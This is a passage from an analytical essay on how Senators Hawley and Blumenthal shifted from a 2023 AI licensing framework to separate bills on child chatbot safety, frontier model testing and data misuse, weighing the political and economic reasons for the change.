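By September 2024 even critics of the industry were asking for other things. Of the four former insiders who testified that month, only David Evan Harris argued for licensing AI companies. Two years later ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sent Senate leaders their minimum demands for a federal law:

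- binding safety standards that the government sets
- mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models, before companies use them internally as well as before release
- freedom for states to go further than Congress

The list does not include a licence, and the groups had also dropped the separate agency, but they kept most of the substance of licensing. A rule that every advanced model must meet a government standard has much the same effect as a licence condition, provided that an official can stop a model that falls short.

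The main economic objection to licensing is that it could entrench large firms. If a licence cost $10 million a year in staff, testing and legal advice, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half its revenue. The large developer might gain if the expense kept rivals out, which is a reason to be suspicious when an industry leader asks for licences. A regulator could also come to rely on the biggest companies for experts and information.

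The 2023 framework dealt with only part of this problem. Its conflict-of-interest rules, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces in full, would have made it harder for companies to capture the regulator, but the senators offered nothing to reduce the cost for small firms.

Their testing bill partly meets the objection, because few small companies train models with more than 10^26 operations. But it has no exemption for the small companies it covers. If fear of entrenchment had driven the change, the senators would probably have added one.

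Hawley and Blumenthal have not said that this argument moved them away from licensing. Hawley distrusts large technology companies, so he had an obvious reason to find the argument persuasive, but he neither defended nor criticised licensing at the September 2024 hearing.

Dropping the licence also failed to satisfy people who oppose government approval of AI. Reason (2025) still described the testing bill as a requirement for approval, although the text sets no standard that a model must meet. Licensing in its 2023 form had lost support, but by September 2026 the power to stop a release was back in serious discussion. The Senate draft that Stan described included it, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had said they supported letting independent watchdogs assess how companies develop AI, according to NPR.

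### Lawsuits, children and public opinion

Hawley came closest to explaining his priorities in the January 2026 Axios interview about his AI strategy. He said Republicans should rally around two populist issues: protecting children from chatbots, and keeping electricity bills down while companies build data centres. He wanted the party to be "absolutely standing on the side of working people". Axios added fear of job losses to the list and described the approach as a bet that these issues could turn Republicans against the technology industry.

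That is a political argument for choosing subjects voters already care about, and it suits the GUARD Act and the data bill well. A licence for model developers is harder to connect to a family's daily life. The senators made some attempt at this connection with the testing bill. Its list of incidents includes damage to labour markets, and Axios quoted both senators on that subject when they announced the bill.

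Blumenthal gave a different reason when the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act. He said the country had learned from social media that it could not rely on companies to regulate themselves. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said, according to his office. This reasoning supports any kind of outside control, including a licence just as much as a ban on companions.

The timing of the chatbot bill suggests that the lawsuits prompted it. The Raines sued in August 2025, the same month that news of Meta's chatbot rules broke. The parents testified on 16 September, and the senators introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later. The parents and the Meta document gave the senators a kind of evidence that supporters of licensing had never had.

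But Hawley had already called for keeping generative AI away from children in June 2023, 16 months before Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, so the idea did not come from the lawsuits. Her case and the Raines' made the proposal urgent and focused it on companions. They do not explain why licensing disappeared, because a senator can support both licensing developers and banning companions for minors. The 2023 framework had combined licensing with limits on AI for children.

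Polls are weak evidence that the public pushed the senators from licensing to child safety. In the Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited, 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety rules for AI. People who want every developer to have a licence would answer yes to that question, as would people who only want chatbots to carry a label. A single poll also cannot show a change in opinion. To show that the public prompted the move, a pollster would have had to ask about the two policies separately, using the same words in 2023 and 2025.

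By May 2026, twenty senators were sponsoring the GUARD Act, while the testing bill had three sponsors, including Blackburn. A senator could support the GUARD Act, a chatbot bill, without taking a position on how powerful AI might become. The source who described the draft to Axios in 2025 said it was based on a similar calculation.

### The case for continuity

Blumenthal called the framework a "comprehensive legislative blueprint" in 2023, according to Inside Privacy. The senators never promised to put all of it into one bill, and much of the text in AGORA has a counterpart in their later work:

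- **Lawsuits:** The framework called for private rights of action over breaches of privacy and other harms. The data bill would create one for the misuse of personal data and creative work.
- **Section 230:** The framework said Congress should clarify that this shield does not cover AI. The pair had already introduced a bill to do so in June 2023.
- **Children:** The "strict limits" on generative AI became a ban on companions and two criminal offences.
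- **Notices:** Users' right to know that they are dealing with an AI system became a duty on every chatbot in the GUARD Act.
- **Testing:** Testing before deployment was a condition of the licence. In 2025 it became the subject of its own bill.
- **Jobs:** The oversight body would have monitored AI's effects on employment, which the Energy Department would now study.

The testing bill still requires the energy secretary's plan for Congress to cover licensing, so the secretary could propose something close to the 2023 framework.

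The same bill comes closest to giving the senators' reason for putting testing first. Its stated purpose, in the U.S. Senate text, is to ensure that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing". On this view, licensing was not a mistake, but Congress needs to know what the licences should guard against. Knowing that would also address the framework's main weakness, which is that it sets no standard for refusing a licence.

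There are two reasons to doubt that this was the plan all along. In 2023 the senators were ready to create a licensing body without waiting for test results, so the argument about evidence came later. They also did not return to licensing when the political mood changed. In their September 2026 letter they warned that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer", Solender reported, but they asked for a vote on the testing bill and not for a power to refuse release, even though other senators were negotiating such a power that month.

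### How far the agenda changed

The senators changed their method more than their aims. They still wanted companies to be liable in court for harm, children to have special protection and the government to examine powerful models. But they gave up on a single regulator that would handle all of this and decide who could build or sell AI. Judges, prosecutors and the Energy Department would now share the work, with none of them responsible for all of it.

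Splitting the agenda let one part advance while others were stuck. The GUARD Act reached the Senate calendar without senators having to settle the dispute over frontier models. But the parts were no longer connected through a licence. A company that failed to report a serious incident could have risked its licence under the framework, whereas a chatbot company that broke the later bills' rules on minors would pay a penalty and could keep selling its models.

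The testing bill would postpone licensing by years. If Congress had passed it on 1 July 2027, the energy secretary's first plan would have been due by 25 June 2028. Congress would then have needed to pass a second law, and the government would have needed to set up an office to carry it out. The first licences could hardly have appeared before 2029, more than five years after the framework. The energy secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, could also satisfy the bill by recommending a very light form of licence.

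None of the three bills includes the 2023 proposals for a licence for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, a right to human review of automated decisions, watermarking of deepfakes, a public database of models and incidents, or export restrictions. Other senators have taken up a few of these, including labels for AI-generated political material. The licence for high-risk uses is the largest loss, because it was the only part of the licensing plan that depended on what a system is used for. If a police force bought a face-matching system that misidentifies people, the testing bill would not require anyone to test it unless its training had used more than 10^26 operations.
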